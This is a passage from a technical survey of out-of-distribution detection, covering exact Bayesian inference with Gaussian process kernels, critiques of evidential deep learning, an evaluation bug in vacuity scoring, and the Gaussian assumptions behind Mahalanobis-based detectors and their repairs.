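When a Bayesian network detects OOD inputs poorly, the approximations may be at fault, because nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large network. D'Angelo and Henning therefore studied infinitely wide networks, for which exact inference is possible. Radford Neal showed in 1996 that a network with one hidden layer and suitably scaled random weights approaches a Gaussian process as its width grows. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its kernel k(x, x′), which the network's activation function determines, gives the prior covariance between the function's values at x and x′.

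With one training input x₁ and label noise of variance s², the posterior variance at x is

k(x, x) − k(x, x₁)² / [k(x₁, x₁) + s²].

The label doesn't appear in this formula, so for a given noise level and training input, the kernel alone determines where uncertainty grows. Suppose the training input is x₁ = 1 and s² is 0.01. The table gives the posterior variance for three kernels. The first is the RBF kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²/2), which depends only on distance. The second is the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases. With a suitable weight variance, it equals x·x′ for positive inputs. Under the third, the function repeats every 2 units.

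| Kernel | x = 0 | x = 1 (training input) | x = 3 | x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBF | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ReLU network | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Periodic | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A detector that flags high variance would work well with the RBF kernel. With the ReLU kernel, it would accept x = 0, because every function under this prior is zero there. With the periodic kernel, it would accept x = 3 and x = 5, because the function must have the same value there as at the training input. In all three columns, the uncertainty away from the data comes from exact Bayesian inference.

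D'Angelo and Henning found the same dependence in two dimensions, with training inputs from two Gaussian clusters. The RBF kernel's uncertainty was low on the clusters and high elsewhere. An infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network fitted the task well, but its uncertainty did not reflect where the data lay. They argue that this uncertainty has no justification as an OOD score because the network's prior variance differs across the input space and its kernel doesn't behave like a measure of distance. On a second dataset of two concentric rings, the uncertainty of ReLU networks was not as high as one would want in the empty centre or in the gap between the rings.

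D'Angelo and Henning sampled the weights of finite-width networks from the posterior using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is slow but comparatively accurate. At moderate widths, the uncertainty already resembled that of the corresponding infinite-width network. It depended on the prior over weights as well as the architecture. In a one-dimensional regression, they compared a prior whose variance shrinks with layer width to one whose variance stays fixed. The networks fit the data under both priors, but their uncertainty away from the data was vastly different.

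The RBF kernel succeeds because the uncertainty that remains after training is roughly a constant minus the input density. The prior variance is constant, and the term subtracted from it resembles a kernel density estimate, which sums small bumps centered on the training inputs. The best-understood case in which Bayesian uncertainty detects OOD inputs is therefore one in which it behaves like a density model. It also has the dependence on coordinates described in the previous section, since distances change when the same objects are recorded differently.

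When D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes on 1,000 images of two handwritten digits at a time, RBF-like kernels had the best test accuracy but no longer detected OOD inputs better than other kernels. Some OOD images were closer to the training digits, in Euclidean distance, than some test digits were. A short length scale therefore made the model uncertain about some test digits, and a long one left some OOD images undetected.

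The uncertainty of an infinitely wide ReLU network did not track the data either. It was much higher for the most uncertain test digit than for the least uncertain picture of clothing. These are the extremes of each group, so the comparison shows that the groups overlap but not how often the detector would err. Stronger evidence comes from the two-dimensional slices of image space that D'Angelo and Henning examined, where the points of lowest uncertainty barely looked like digits.

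These experiments are small. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) acknowledge in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, a workshop version of the same argument, that the computation required limited them to low-dimensional problems. The results show that exact inference is not enough for good detection, but not how an exact posterior would perform on a standard image benchmark.

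### Evidential deep learning

Evidential deep learning replaces the many networks of the Bayesian approach with one. For each input, the network outputs K positive numbers α₁, …, α_K, which define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of K class probabilities. Its average probability for class i is αᵢ/S, where S is the sum of the α's, and a larger S concentrates the distribution around that average. Users often read αᵢ − 1 as the amount of evidence for class i. Vacuity, defined as K/S, then measures how little evidence there is.

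With three classes, α = (1, 1, 1) means no evidence and gives a vacuity of 1. Both (28, 1, 1) and (10, 10, 10) give a vacuity of 0.1, but (28, 1, 1) describes a confident prediction, while (10, 10, 10) supposedly describes an input that is ambiguous rather than unfamiliar. The method thus appears to separate ambiguity from lack of evidence in a single pass.

The difficulty is that training data contain labels and never the correct amount of uncertainty about the class probabilities. A common training loss for an input x with label y is

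E[−log π_y] + λ·KL(Dir(α(x)) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1)),

where the expectation is over class probabilities π drawn from the network's Dirichlet distribution. The first term rewards concentrated probability on the observed label. The second penalises departures from the flat distribution, with a strength λ that the developer chooses.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what this loss teaches a network. The log density of a Dirichlet distribution is the sum of (αᵢ − 1)·log πᵢ plus a constant. The expected log loss at x is minus the sum of p(i | x)·log πᵢ, which has the same form, so the two terms combine into a single KL divergence from a fixed target. The loss is lowest when

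αᵢ(x) = 1 + p(i | x)/λ, and therefore S = K + 1/λ.

This solution does not depend on the number of training examples. With ten classes and λ = 0.01, S is 110 and the vacuity is 0.09 for every ID input, even after infinitely many examples. With λ = 0.1, the vacuity is 0.5. Epistemic uncertainty about ID inputs should disappear with enough data, but here the developer's choice of λ fixes it in advance.

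Shen and colleagues checked this by training on samples of increasing size. Test accuracy rose while the average epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. The supposed aleatoric uncertainty also changed with λ, a training setting that has no effect on the randomness of the labels. Their theorem replaces part of an earlier critique by Viktor Bengs and colleagues, who had reached a similar conclusion with proofs that wrongly treated the differential entropy of a distribution concentrated on one point as zero, when it is minus infinity.

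Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, use a different standard. The uncertainty an evidential network reports at x should match the spread of predictions at x from an ordinary classifier retrained many times, each time on a fresh training set of the same size. In a simulation with one input variable and 100 retrainings, the evidential networks' uncertainty differed substantially from this spread, especially where there were no training data. Without the penalty term, one common type of loss drove the network towards complete certainty. The penalty acts as an "uncertainty budget" for the training inputs, and λ sets the size of the budget.

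### Why a faulty measure can still detect

Jürgens and colleagues point out that OOD detection needs only a relative score. A vacuity of 0.09 may be meaningless as an amount of ignorance, but it is useful if OOD inputs get higher values. The formula for S doesn't guarantee higher values for OOD inputs, because the loss above evaluates the network only on ID inputs.

Shen and colleagues offer an explanation based on the energy score. Many evidential networks set αᵢ = exp(zᵢ), where zᵢ is the logit of class i, so log S equals the energy score. Vacuity falls whenever the energy score rises, so the two give the same detector. Training with OOD examples also resembles energy fine-tuning, because the evidential loss pushes S towards a large value on ID images and towards K on OOD images. Shen and colleagues conclude that evidential networks are better understood as energy-based OOD detectors than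 as measures of uncertainty.

The algebra behind their theorem makes this point more exact for training with OOD examples. Suppose ID and OOD examples count equally, and the loss on each OOD example is only the penalty term, λ times the KL divergence from the network's distribution to the flat one. Let D again be the probability that an input is ID. The optimum is then αᵢ(x) = 1 + D·p(i | x)/λ, so S = K + D/λ. Ranking inputs by S is therefore the same as ranking them by D, the optimal score for the OOD data used in training. The likelihood ratio, not the theory of evidence, would justify using the network as a detector.

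The experimental support for the energy interpretation is mixed. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, Shen and colleagues tried four values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 and measured the average AUROC over four OOD datasets. Smaller values gave better detection, which fits the idea that a detector benefits from a large target for S on ID images. However, an evidential method trained with OOD images had no clear advantage over one trained without them. If these networks work as energy-based detectors, OOD examples should help considerably, as they did in the experiments of Bitterwolf and colleagues. Shen and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear advantage to the method's sensitivity to architecture.

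Shen and colleagues also tested a fix called Bootstrap Distillation, which trains several classifiers on random subsets of the data, then trains one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The resulting uncertainty does shrink as data accumulate. This method and an older one that distils an ensemble detected OOD inputs better than the standard evidential methods, most clearly with CIFAR-100 as ID data. The measure with the stronger theoretical basis also performed better, although the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of a meaningful target from that of training several networks. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes that, with enough data, the classifiers will agree on ID inputs and keep disagreeing on OOD inputs, an assumption D'Angelo and Henning had found unreliable.

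### Counting the classes

Some of the reported success of vacuity comes from an evaluation error. McNamara (2026), in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, examined language models fine-tuned to answer multiple-choice questions, where K is the number of answer options. If an ID question has S = 18, an OOD question has S = 20, and both have four options, their vacuities (K/S) are 0.22 and 0.20, so the ID question scores as slightly more likely to be OOD. If the evaluation code mistakenly uses K = 5 for the OOD question, its vacuity rises to 0.25 and the order reverses, even though the model hasn't changed.

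McNamara found this mistake in the published code for IB-EDL, an evidential method for language models. The ID dataset had four options per question. The code used five for two sets of science questions, ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy, although 99.5% of their questions have four. The table shows the AUROC of vacuity with this code for Llama3-8B. The original setting was correct for the mathematics questions, which have four options, so McNamara added the mismatch there only as a test.

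| OOD questions | Standard method, K = 5 | Standard method, K = 4 | IB-EDL, K = 5 | IB-EDL, K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.855 | 0.546 | 0.961 | 0.596 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.866 | 0.601 | 0.967 | 0.670 |
| Mathematics | 0.951 | 0.918 | 0.979 | 0.865 |

In a separate test, McNamara added a fifth class with no evidence to the OOD questions only, and the AUROC rose from 0.581 to 0.851. When the same class was added to the in-distribution questions as well, the AUROC stayed at 0.581. McNamara proves that it cannot change in this case, because adding the class to every question preserves the order of all the scores.

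The wrong setting appears to have started in an older codebase and spread to at least two later projects. It applied to every method within each project, so McNamara does not think it favoured one over another. The corrected figures may also be low partly because the ARC questions resemble the ID questions and may count as near-OOD. The corrected detector still works well on mathematics questions. Image benchmarks normally apply one classifier with a fixed set of classes to both ID and OOD images, so this error does not explain the results of Shen and colleagues.

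### What an OOD benchmark measures

Papers on uncertainty often present a high AUROC on OOD data as evidence that a method measures epistemic uncertainty well. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) argue that this inference is invalid. They observe that common measures of epistemic uncertainty estimate regret, the expected loss of the model's prediction minus that of the best possible prediction for the same input. If 60% of annotators call an ambiguous image a cat, a model that predicts 0.9 for "cat" has a regret of (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09 under squared error. A model that predicts 0.6 has no regret, even though its answer is uncertain.

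By contrast, the best possible OOD score is the likelihood ratio, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. This ratio depends only on how likely an input is under the ID and OOD distributions, not on the labels or the model's errors. With more training data, a suitable model's regret on ID inputs approaches zero, while the likelihood ratio stays the same.

Paplhám and colleagues illustrate the difference with a one-dimensional regression problem in which they know every relevant quantity. In one region the true function oscillates quickly, in another there are few training inputs, and in a third the labels are very noisy. A system that minimises regret should abstain where its predictions are wrong, one that minimises total error should abstain where the labels are noisy, and an optimal OOD detector flags the region with few training inputs.

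They then compared fourteen methods, including Bayesian approximations, ensembles and evidential networks, on CIFAR-10H, which provides about fifty human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. They used the spread of these labels in place of the true class probabilities. Under the log loss, the ranking of methods by regret had a Spearman correlation of 0.18 with their ranking on near-OOD detection and 0.04 with that on far-OOD detection. Chance variation between training runs doesn't explain these low correlations, because two runs of the regret test had a correlation of 0.93.

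The strength of the disagreement varied across datasets and loss functions. The correlations were 0.64 and 0.47 on a dataset of face images with age estimates, and ranged from 0.22 to 0.53 on CIFAR-10H under two other loss functions. With only fourteen methods, the rank correlation of 0.18 is also compatible with a moderate relationship. The experiment measures regret only on ID images, because regret requires true class probabilities, and a picture of an apple has none when the classes are airplane, bird and truck. The theoretical argument doesn't depend on these correlations, since the two optimal scores are different functions.

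Correct uncertainty estimates are neither necessary nor sufficient for good OOD detection. The evidential networks' uncertainty fails to vanish on ID inputs, which is a serious defect in a measure of ignorance but does not harm detection as long as OOD inputs get even higher values. With exact Bayesian inference and a periodic kernel, low uncertainty at x = 3 is correct if the function really is periodic, because the model can predict the value there, but the detector then fails to flag an input far from the training data.

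### Choosing a better prior

Defenders of Bayesian networks can reply that a posterior is only as good as its prior, so the remedy is a better prior rather than less Bayesian inference. D'Angelo and Henning's own experiments partly support this. When they replaced the ReLU with a cosine activation, whose kernel is close to the RBF kernel, the uncertainty in the two-cluster problem became qualitatively the same as with the RBF kernel. A network built from Gaussian-shaped units behaved similarly near the data, but its uncertainty decreased farther from the data. Both patterns also appeared in finite networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

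For other architectures, researchers have proposed choosing the weight prior so that the network approximates a Gaussian process with known behaviour. These methods enforce the match on a chosen set of inputs. D'Angelo and Henning give an example of a network with 3,000 hidden units whose prior matches a Gaussian process inside a chosen interval but not outside it. To get high uncertainty on OOD inputs, the developer would have to choose a set that covers the regions where those inputs occur. D'Angelo and Henning compare this to training on OOD data, which also requires knowledge of OOD inputs that the developer lacks.

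A prior that helps detection can also make predictions worse. D'Angelo and Henning compared the periodic kernel with the RBF kernel on data from a periodic function. The average squared test error was 0.014 with the periodic kernel and 0.029 with the RBF kernel, although both figures varied a good deal. The periodic kernel also gave the observed data a higher probability, which made it the better model by the usual Bayesian standard, but its uncertainty did not rise away from the data. A developer who switched to the RBF kernel to improve detection would be discarding the correct assumption that the function is periodic.

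The image results show that the RBF kernel isn't a general remedy either. D'Angelo and Henning suggest that it might work with a distance that reflects similarity between images instead of differences between pixels. Detection would then depend less on the prior and more on whether ID inputs form compact groups in the chosen features. Bayesian mixture models fitted to a trained network's features, covered in the next section, depend on similar assumptions about the shape of those groups.

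## Gaussian models of network features: measuring the assumptions

The Mahalanobis score comes from a model in which the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. Researchers can check this assumption against real features, which is possible for few other detectors. They can also change the features to fit the model better and see whether detection improves.

### From the softmax to Gaussian features

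As explained earlier, the Mahalanobis score ranks inputs by their density under the best-fitting class, where each class i has Gaussian features φ with mean μᵢ and all classes share a covariance matrix S. Apart from a constant, the log density of class i at φ is

−½(φ − μᵢ)ᵀS⁻¹(φ − μᵢ) = −½φᵀS⁻¹φ + μᵢᵀS⁻¹φ − ½μᵢᵀS⁻¹μᵢ.

On the right side, the term −½φᵀS⁻¹φ is the same for every class, so it cancels when Bayes' rule converts the densities into class probabilities. The remaining terms are linear in φ. If the classes are equally common, the class probabilities are therefore a softmax of linear logits, as in the last layer of a neural classifier.

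Gaussian features with a shared covariance lead to a softmax classifier. Lee and colleagues use this to justify the model, reasoning that the features of a trained softmax classifier "might also follow" Gaussian distributions.

But the converse doesn't hold. Any class densities of the form g(φ)·exp(wᵢᵀφ + cᵢ) lead to a softmax of linear logits, whatever the shared factor g is. The Gaussian model is the special case g(φ) = exp(−½φᵀS⁻¹φ). A softmax classifier learns the ratios between class densities, and g cancels out of these ratios. OOD detection depends heavily on g, because g determines how fast the density falls with distance from all the classes.

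Lee and colleagues offered two pieces of evidence that real features fit the Gaussian model. Assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean, by Mahalanobis distance, was about as accurate as the softmax classifier on three datasets. A two-dimensional plot of CIFAR-10 features also showed ten separate clusters. Both results show that the classes are well separated, which can also be true of features that are not Gaussian.

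The Mahalanobis detector also needed two additions that do not follow from the Gaussian model, altering the inputs and combining layers, to perform best in its first comparison. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as OOD data, the plain Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 45.5%, lower than the maximum softmax probability's 67.5% but much higher than ODIN's 13.5%. The two additions reduced the Mahalanobis detector's FPR95 to 3.6%.

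### Measuring norms, tails and variances

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested the Gaussian model on large ImageNet classifiers, where the Mahalanobis score's performance varies widely. Their main example is SwinV2-B, an image transformer with 1,024 features and 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet. Its Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO, a set of OOD images cleaned of ImageNet classes. ViT-B-augreg, a less accurate transformer trained with a carefully tuned combination of data augmentation and regularisation, had an FPR95 of only 31.3%.

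One check uses the norm, or length, of the feature vector. The squared norm of a standard Gaussian vector with 1,024 components averages 1,024, with a standard deviation of √2,048, or about 45. The norm is therefore about 32, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, or 2% of the norm. Real features have unequal variances, and this percentage is larger if a few directions dominate. It would be about 23% if the features had a mean of zero and all their variance were divided equally among ten directions.

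Müller and Hein allowed for this by simulating features from the Gaussians they had fitted to SwinV2-B, using its class means and shared covariance. The simulated feature norms varied little, while the real norms had heavy tails and varied much more, both between and within classes.

They also examined the tails with quantile plots. They subtracted the class mean from each training feature vector, standardised the result, and compared its quantiles along three directions with those of a standard normal distribution, in which about one value in a thousand is above 3.1. SwinV2-B and another transformer, DeiT3-B, had many more extreme values than a normal distribution, while ViT-B-augreg was close to normal.

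These plots pool all the classes, so they can't distinguish non-Gaussian classes from Gaussian classes with unequal variances. If every class were Gaussian, but half had a variance of 0.25 and half a variance of 1.75, the pooled variance would be 1, yet values beyond ±4 would be about twenty times as common as in a standard normal distribution. The wide spread of norms within classes is more direct evidence against the Gaussian shape.

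To test the shared covariance separately, Müller and Hein calculated how far each class's variance differs from the shared variance, relative to the latter, and averaged the square of this difference over all directions. If class i has covariance Sᵢ and there are d features, the result is

[2·tr(A²) + (tr A)²] / [d(d + 2)], where A = S^(−1/2)(Sᵢ − S)S^(−1/2).

They then averaged this value over the classes. If a class has 1.5 times the shared variance in every direction, A is half the identity matrix and the formula gives 0.25. SwinV2-B scored 0.26, which corresponds to class variances that typically differ from the shared variance by about 50%. ViT-B-augreg scored 0.05, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 22%. With more than a thousand training images per class, sampling error in Gaussian data would add only about 0.002 to the score.

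Linderman, Cowan and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion with a different measure in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*. They compared the covariance matrices of all pairs of ImageNet classes in the features of a vision transformer and found systematically larger differences than between matrices simulated from a single true covariance. They also found that a class with above-average variance in one direction tends to have above-average variance in nearly all the others, so much of the difference between classes is in overall scale.

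### Scaling features to unit length

Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its norm before estimating the means and covariance, and does the same to the feature vector of each new input. This keeps the vector's direction and discards its length. The table shows six of the models for which they report variance deviations. All six were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of images. ViT-B-augreg2 comes from the same pretrained network as ViT-B-augreg but was fine-tuned with different learning rates and augmentations.

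| Model | Deviation, original | Deviation, scaled | NINCO FPR95, original | NINCO FPR95, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| DeiT3-B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 52.5% | 38.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 30.3% | 22.4% |
| EVA02-B | 0.21 | 0.14 | 31.7% | 23.8% |
| ViT-B-augreg2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 69.8% | 45.9% |
| ViT-B-augreg | 0.05 | 0.05 | 31.3% | 35.7% |

Scaling also moved the quantile plots closer to normal for the models with heavy tails. Across all 44 models that Müller and Hein tested, the mean FPR95 on five OOD datasets fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Three models got worse: the base and large versions of ViT-augreg with ImageNet-21K pretraining, and a ResNet-50. For the tiny and small versions of that ViT, the mean FPR95 over the five datasets fell by 7.5 and 5.0 points, but on NINCO alone the tiny version got slightly worse and the small one hardly changed.

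A better covariance fit should also spread false alarms more evenly over the classes. With the original SwinV2-B features, the 5% of ID test images that the detector flagged came from 634 of the 1,000 classes, and with scaled features they came from 728. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so flagging 5% of them at random would reach about 923 classes. The false alarms are therefore still unevenly spread with scaled features.

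### Better fit or removed confounder

Müller and Hein attribute the score's failures to violations of its assumptions. In their measurements, the features of the ViT-augreg models already fit these assumptions, and scaling did not help the larger of these models. The two fine-tuned versions of ViT-B are especially comparable because they share an architecture and pretraining. The version with the worse fit had more than twice the FPR95 of the other, and scaling improved it greatly.

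Besides improving the fit, scaling removes the feature norm as a confounder. In SwinV2-B, inputs with small feature norms also had small Mahalanobis distances, whether they were ID or OOD, so the norm affected the score without indicating whether an input was OOD.

Müller and Hein isolated this effect in another experiment by multiplying the features of OOD images by a constant. They left the ID features, class means and covariance unchanged, so the quality of the Gaussian fit stayed the same. Doubling the OOD features reduced the FPR95 to zero. Halving them raised it to 100%, and it stayed there even when every OOD feature vector was zero.

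A Mahalanobis detector could accept the zero vector even if the features were exactly Gaussian, because it flags inputs that are too far from every class mean but not those that are unusually close to one. With 1,024 features, the squared Mahalanobis distance of ID inputs from their own class mean averages 1,024, and a threshold of about 1,100 would accept 95% of them. The zero vector's squared distance from the mean of class i is μᵢᵀS⁻¹μᵢ, so the detector accepts it if this value is below the threshold for any class. The same effect occurs at the mean of a high-dimensional Gaussian, where the density is highest but almost no samples fall.

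This problem occurs in practice with simple images, such as black or single-colour ones, which often produce small activations and therefore small feature norms. Müller and Hein tested 17 kinds of synthetic images that should be easy to detect and counted an FPR95 of 10% or more as a failure. The original score failed on 10 of them with SwinV2-B and on 14 with a transformer pretrained on images and captions. After scaling, it passed every test with both models.

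The deviation score also poorly predicts which models detect OOD inputs well. Across the eleven distinct models for which Müller and Hein report it, its rank correlation (Spearman) with the FPR95 on NINCO is about 0.07 for the original features. For the scaled features it is about −0.3, so the models with better fits tended to detect slightly worse. SwinV2-B and ConvNeXtV2-B have similar deviations, but their original FPR95s are 58.2% and 30.3%. The reduction in deviation from scaling correlates somewhat better with the reduction in FPR95, at about 0.45, though eleven models are too few to establish a relationship.

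Unit-length features can't be exactly Gaussian either, because they all lie on the surface of a sphere, and a Gaussian with variance in every direction assigns that surface zero probability. The quantile plots can still look normal because each coordinate of a random point on a sphere in 1,024 dimensions is nearly Gaussian. In the norm check, scaling the features to unit length reduces the spread of their norms from much too large to zero, which is much closer to the 2% of a standard Gaussian. Making the violation milder in this way may be enough for a detector.

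Removing the norm doesn't fully explain the repaired score's performance either. Nearest-neighbour distance also uses unit-length features, but its mean FPR95 over the 44 models was 48.9%, so the means and covariance of the Gaussian model also help. The experiments support using the Gaussian model to find and repair a fault in the score, but they don't show that the repaired score works because the features are close to Gaussian.

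### Greater rigour under the same assumption

Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep the Gaussian assumption and correct a later step. Under the model, ID inputs come from a mixture of all the classes, so their density is a sum over the classes. The Mahalanobis score uses only the nearest class. Morteza and Li's GEM score includes all of them:

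GEM(φ) = log Σᵢ exp(−½(φ − μᵢ)ᵀS⁻¹(φ − μᵢ)).

If the classes are equally common, GEM ranks inputs in the same order as the model's density. Morteza and Li describe GEM as "theoretically more rigorous" than the Mahalanobis score and equally strong in practice. The table shows mean results over six OOD datasets.

| ID data | Mahalanobis FPR95 | GEM FPR95 | Energy score FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36.96% | 37.21% | 33.01% |
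| CIFAR-100 | 57.01% | 57.03% | 73.60% |

The extra rigour made almost no difference, and the Mahalanobis score did slightly better. The reason, Morteza and Li explain, is that the log of a sum of K exponentials exceeds the largest exponent by at most log K, which is 4.6 for 100 classes. The excess comes near this limit only when the input is almost equally close to all the classes. If the two nearest classes have exponents of −50 and −60, including the second raises the score by 0.00005.

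GEM corrects this small error but keeps the Gaussian assumption. Morteza and Li cite Lee and colleagues' experiments as evidence for this assumption and add a plot of the features. They also define the ideal detector as one that thresholds the ID density, which is optimal only if OOD inputs are uniformly distributed.

The guarantees for GEM are weaker than the paper's title suggests. They assume that OOD features are Gaussian with the same covariance as the ID classes, and they concern the difference between the average ID and OOD scores after removing the logarithm from GEM. For an ID input with 512 features, the average contribution of its own class to this score is 2^(−256), or about 10^(−77). The difference between the two averages is therefore nearly zero however well the detector works, and it doesn't bound the FPR95. In Morteza and Li's simulations, detection improves with distance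 between ID and OOD features and deteriorates with more classes, as expected.

### The relative score and the probability of a new class

In 2021, Ren and colleagues proposed subtracting a second distance. The relative Mahalanobis score is

maxᵢ [(φ − μ₀)ᵀS₀⁻¹(φ − μ₀) − (φ − μᵢ)ᵀS⁻¹(φ − μᵢ)],

where μ₀ and S₀ are the mean and covariance of all the training features together, ignoring their classes. Apart from a constant, it is twice the log of a likelihood ratio between the best-fitting class and a single broad Gaussian. The broad Gaussian is a stand-in for the out-distribution, where the plain score implicitly uses a uniform one.

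An invented example shows what the subtraction does. Suppose 24 of 1,024 features have different means in different classes, while the other 1,000 have the same distribution in every class. All features are independent and have a variance of 1 within each class. Among ID inputs, the squared distance to the class mean has a standard deviation of about 45, nearly all of it due to the 1,000 uninformative features. An OOD input that adds 40 to this distance through the informative features is less than one standard deviation above the ID average.

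In the relative score, the 1,000 uninformative features cancel. If the class means are widely spread, the global distance hardly depends on the other 24 features, so the standard deviation drops to about 7. The same OOD input is now almost six standard deviations from the average. However, the relative score can't detect an OOD input that is unusual only in the uninformative features, no matter how unusual it is.

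Linderman and colleagues derive nearly the same score from a Dirichlet process mixture. This is a Bayesian clustering model with no fixed number of clusters, so a new input always has some chance of belonging to a cluster that has not appeared before. It is nonparametric in the sense that the number of clusters can grow with the data. The relative weights of the possibilities for an input x are

- Nᵢ·p(x | training inputs of class i) for a known class with Nᵢ training inputs, and
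- α·p(x | new class) for a new class, where α is a constant that the developer sets.

For example, suppose two classes have 100 training images each and α is 10. If the density of x is 0.002 under one class, practically zero under the other and 0.01 under a new class, the combined weight of the known classes is 0.2 and the weight of a new class is 0.1. The probability that x belongs to a new class is then one third.

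This model explicitly treats OOD inputs as members of new classes, whose means follow the same Gaussian distribution as the means of known classes. This is reasonable for an unfamiliar animal shown to an animal classifier, but not for a black image or a camera fault.

Müller and Hein's results over 44 models fit this interpretation. On the two near-OOD datasets, the relative score had a mean FPR95 of 58.8%, compared with 62.5% for the plain Mahalanobis score. On the three far-OOD datasets, it was about one point worse. Scaling the features to unit length removed the near-OOD advantage, with 53.3% for the relative score and 52.9% for the plain one. With the scaled features, the relative score was four points worse over all five datasets, even though it has a more explicit derivation as a likelihood ratio.

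The link between the relative score and the Bayesian model is also approximate. Linderman and colleagues prove that, after rescaling, the two scores differ by at most slightly more than log K with high probability. The result requires large classes and a within-class covariance that is small compared with S₀ in every direction. The second condition can't hold when there are no more classes than features, because K class means can differ in at most K − 1 directions. For CIFAR-10 and the 512 features of a ResNet-18, at least 503 directions have the same variance within classes as overall. Linderman and colleagues still find that the scores correspond closely in experiments, so the approximation seems to work outside the conditions of the proof.

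### Letting each class have its own covariance

If classes differ in covariance, a separate matrix for each class can model those differences, but estimating it takes a lot of data. A covariance matrix for 1,024 features has 524,800 distinct entries, while ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class. The estimate is least reliable in directions with little variance, which the Mahalanobis distance weights most heavily. A shared matrix is wrong for most classes, but it can still give a better detector because it is estimated from more than a million images.

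Müller and Hein report that more flexible Gaussian mixtures have worked on small datasets when the network's training was also changed. Attempts to use them as post-hoc detectors on ImageNet have so far failed. A model with weaker, more realistic assumptions can therefore still detect worse, because it has more parameters to estimate.

Linderman and colleagues use a hierarchical model to seek a compromise between shared and separate covariances. Each class has its own covariance matrix, but a prior distribution pulls these matrices towards a common one. A very strong prior reproduces the shared covariance, and a very weak one leaves the classes independent. An iterative algorithm sets the prior's strength to the value that makes the training features most probable, so this step needs no OOD data.

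Even this model can overfit when there are many features, so Linderman and colleagues also tried simpler versions that estimate only a variance for each feature. One of these couples the variances within a class, which fits their finding that a class tends to vary more or less than average in nearly all directions at once. They report improvements over existing methods on the OpenOOD benchmark, especially where classes differ in covariance and have relatively few training examples. These are the conditions in which the theory predicts that a hierarchical model should help.

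### Predicting success from feature geometry

A developer could look for any measurable property that predicts good detection, without asking whether features are Gaussian. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) compared many such properties across pretrained image models, all calculated from ID features alone, and found that the best predictor was the product of two numbers.

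The local intrinsic dimension describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. On a flat sheet, doubling the distance quadruples the number of neighbours, so the dimension is 2 even if the sheet lies in a 1,024-dimensional space. The spectral slope describes how steeply the within-class variance falls from the direction with the most variance to the one with the least. Models with a lower product of these two quantities generally had a lower FPR95, for both the plain and the relative Mahalanobis score.

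Janiak and colleagues found the product empirically, by correlating candidate measures with OOD results, so its success on the same models probably overstates how well it would predict results on new ones. They offer a partial explanation for the relationship. A squared Mahalanobis distance equals the ordinary squared distance from the class mean multiplied by a factor that depends on direction. Dimension and slope help to predict how much the logarithm of this Mahalanobis score varies among ID inputs. However, low variation does not guarantee separation from OOD inputs, and Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that no single geometric number should explain performance in every case.

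They also generalised unit-length scaling by dividing each feature vector z by ‖z‖^β. Setting β to 0 leaves the features unchanged, and setting it to 1 gives Mahalanobis++. A negative β exaggerates differences in norm. With β = −1, for example, norms of 20 and 40 become 400 and 1,600.

If detection improved because the features fit a Gaussian more closely, the best β should generally even out the norms. Janiak and colleagues found that the best β varied widely between models and OOD datasets and was sometimes negative. A negative β exaggerates the differences between norms, which presumably makes the features less Gaussian, but in those cases it separated ID from OOD inputs better. Scaling features to unit length also helped less on their models than on Müller and Hein's. Over twelve models and five OOD datasets, it reduced the mean FPR95 only from 37.2% to 36.0%, and two vision transformers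 got about three points worse.

Janiak and colleagues propose choosing β for each model from ID data alone. They calculate the product of dimension and slope for a range of β values and select the most pronounced turning point of the curve. This is the curve's maximum for some models and its minimum for others, although a lower product goes with better detection across models. The correlation that motivated the product therefore doesn't explain the rule. The rule gave a mean FPR95 of 35.3% and beat both the original and the unit-length features on seven of the twelve models.

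## Experiments that test the stated reason for a method's success

A detector can work for a reason other than the one its designers give. Researchers can test the stated reason by measuring whether its premises hold, or by ablation, in which they remove the part of the method that supposedly explains its success and check whether performance drops. Sometimes they can test the reason with simple algebra, without running an experiment.

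### The energy score and input density

Liu and colleagues derive the energy score from energy-based models, which turn any function E(x, y) into probabilities by exponentiating −E and dividing by the total. If E(x, y) is minus the logit of class y, the class probabilities are the ordinary softmax. Applied to inputs instead of labels, the same recipe gives a density

p(x) = Σᵢ exp(zᵢ(x)) / Z,

where Z is the integral of the numerator over all possible inputs. The energy score is the log of the numerator, so it rises whenever this density rises. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features*, give this formula and call the energy score "provably aligned with the density of inputs". They use the score in BATS, a method that clips extreme features.

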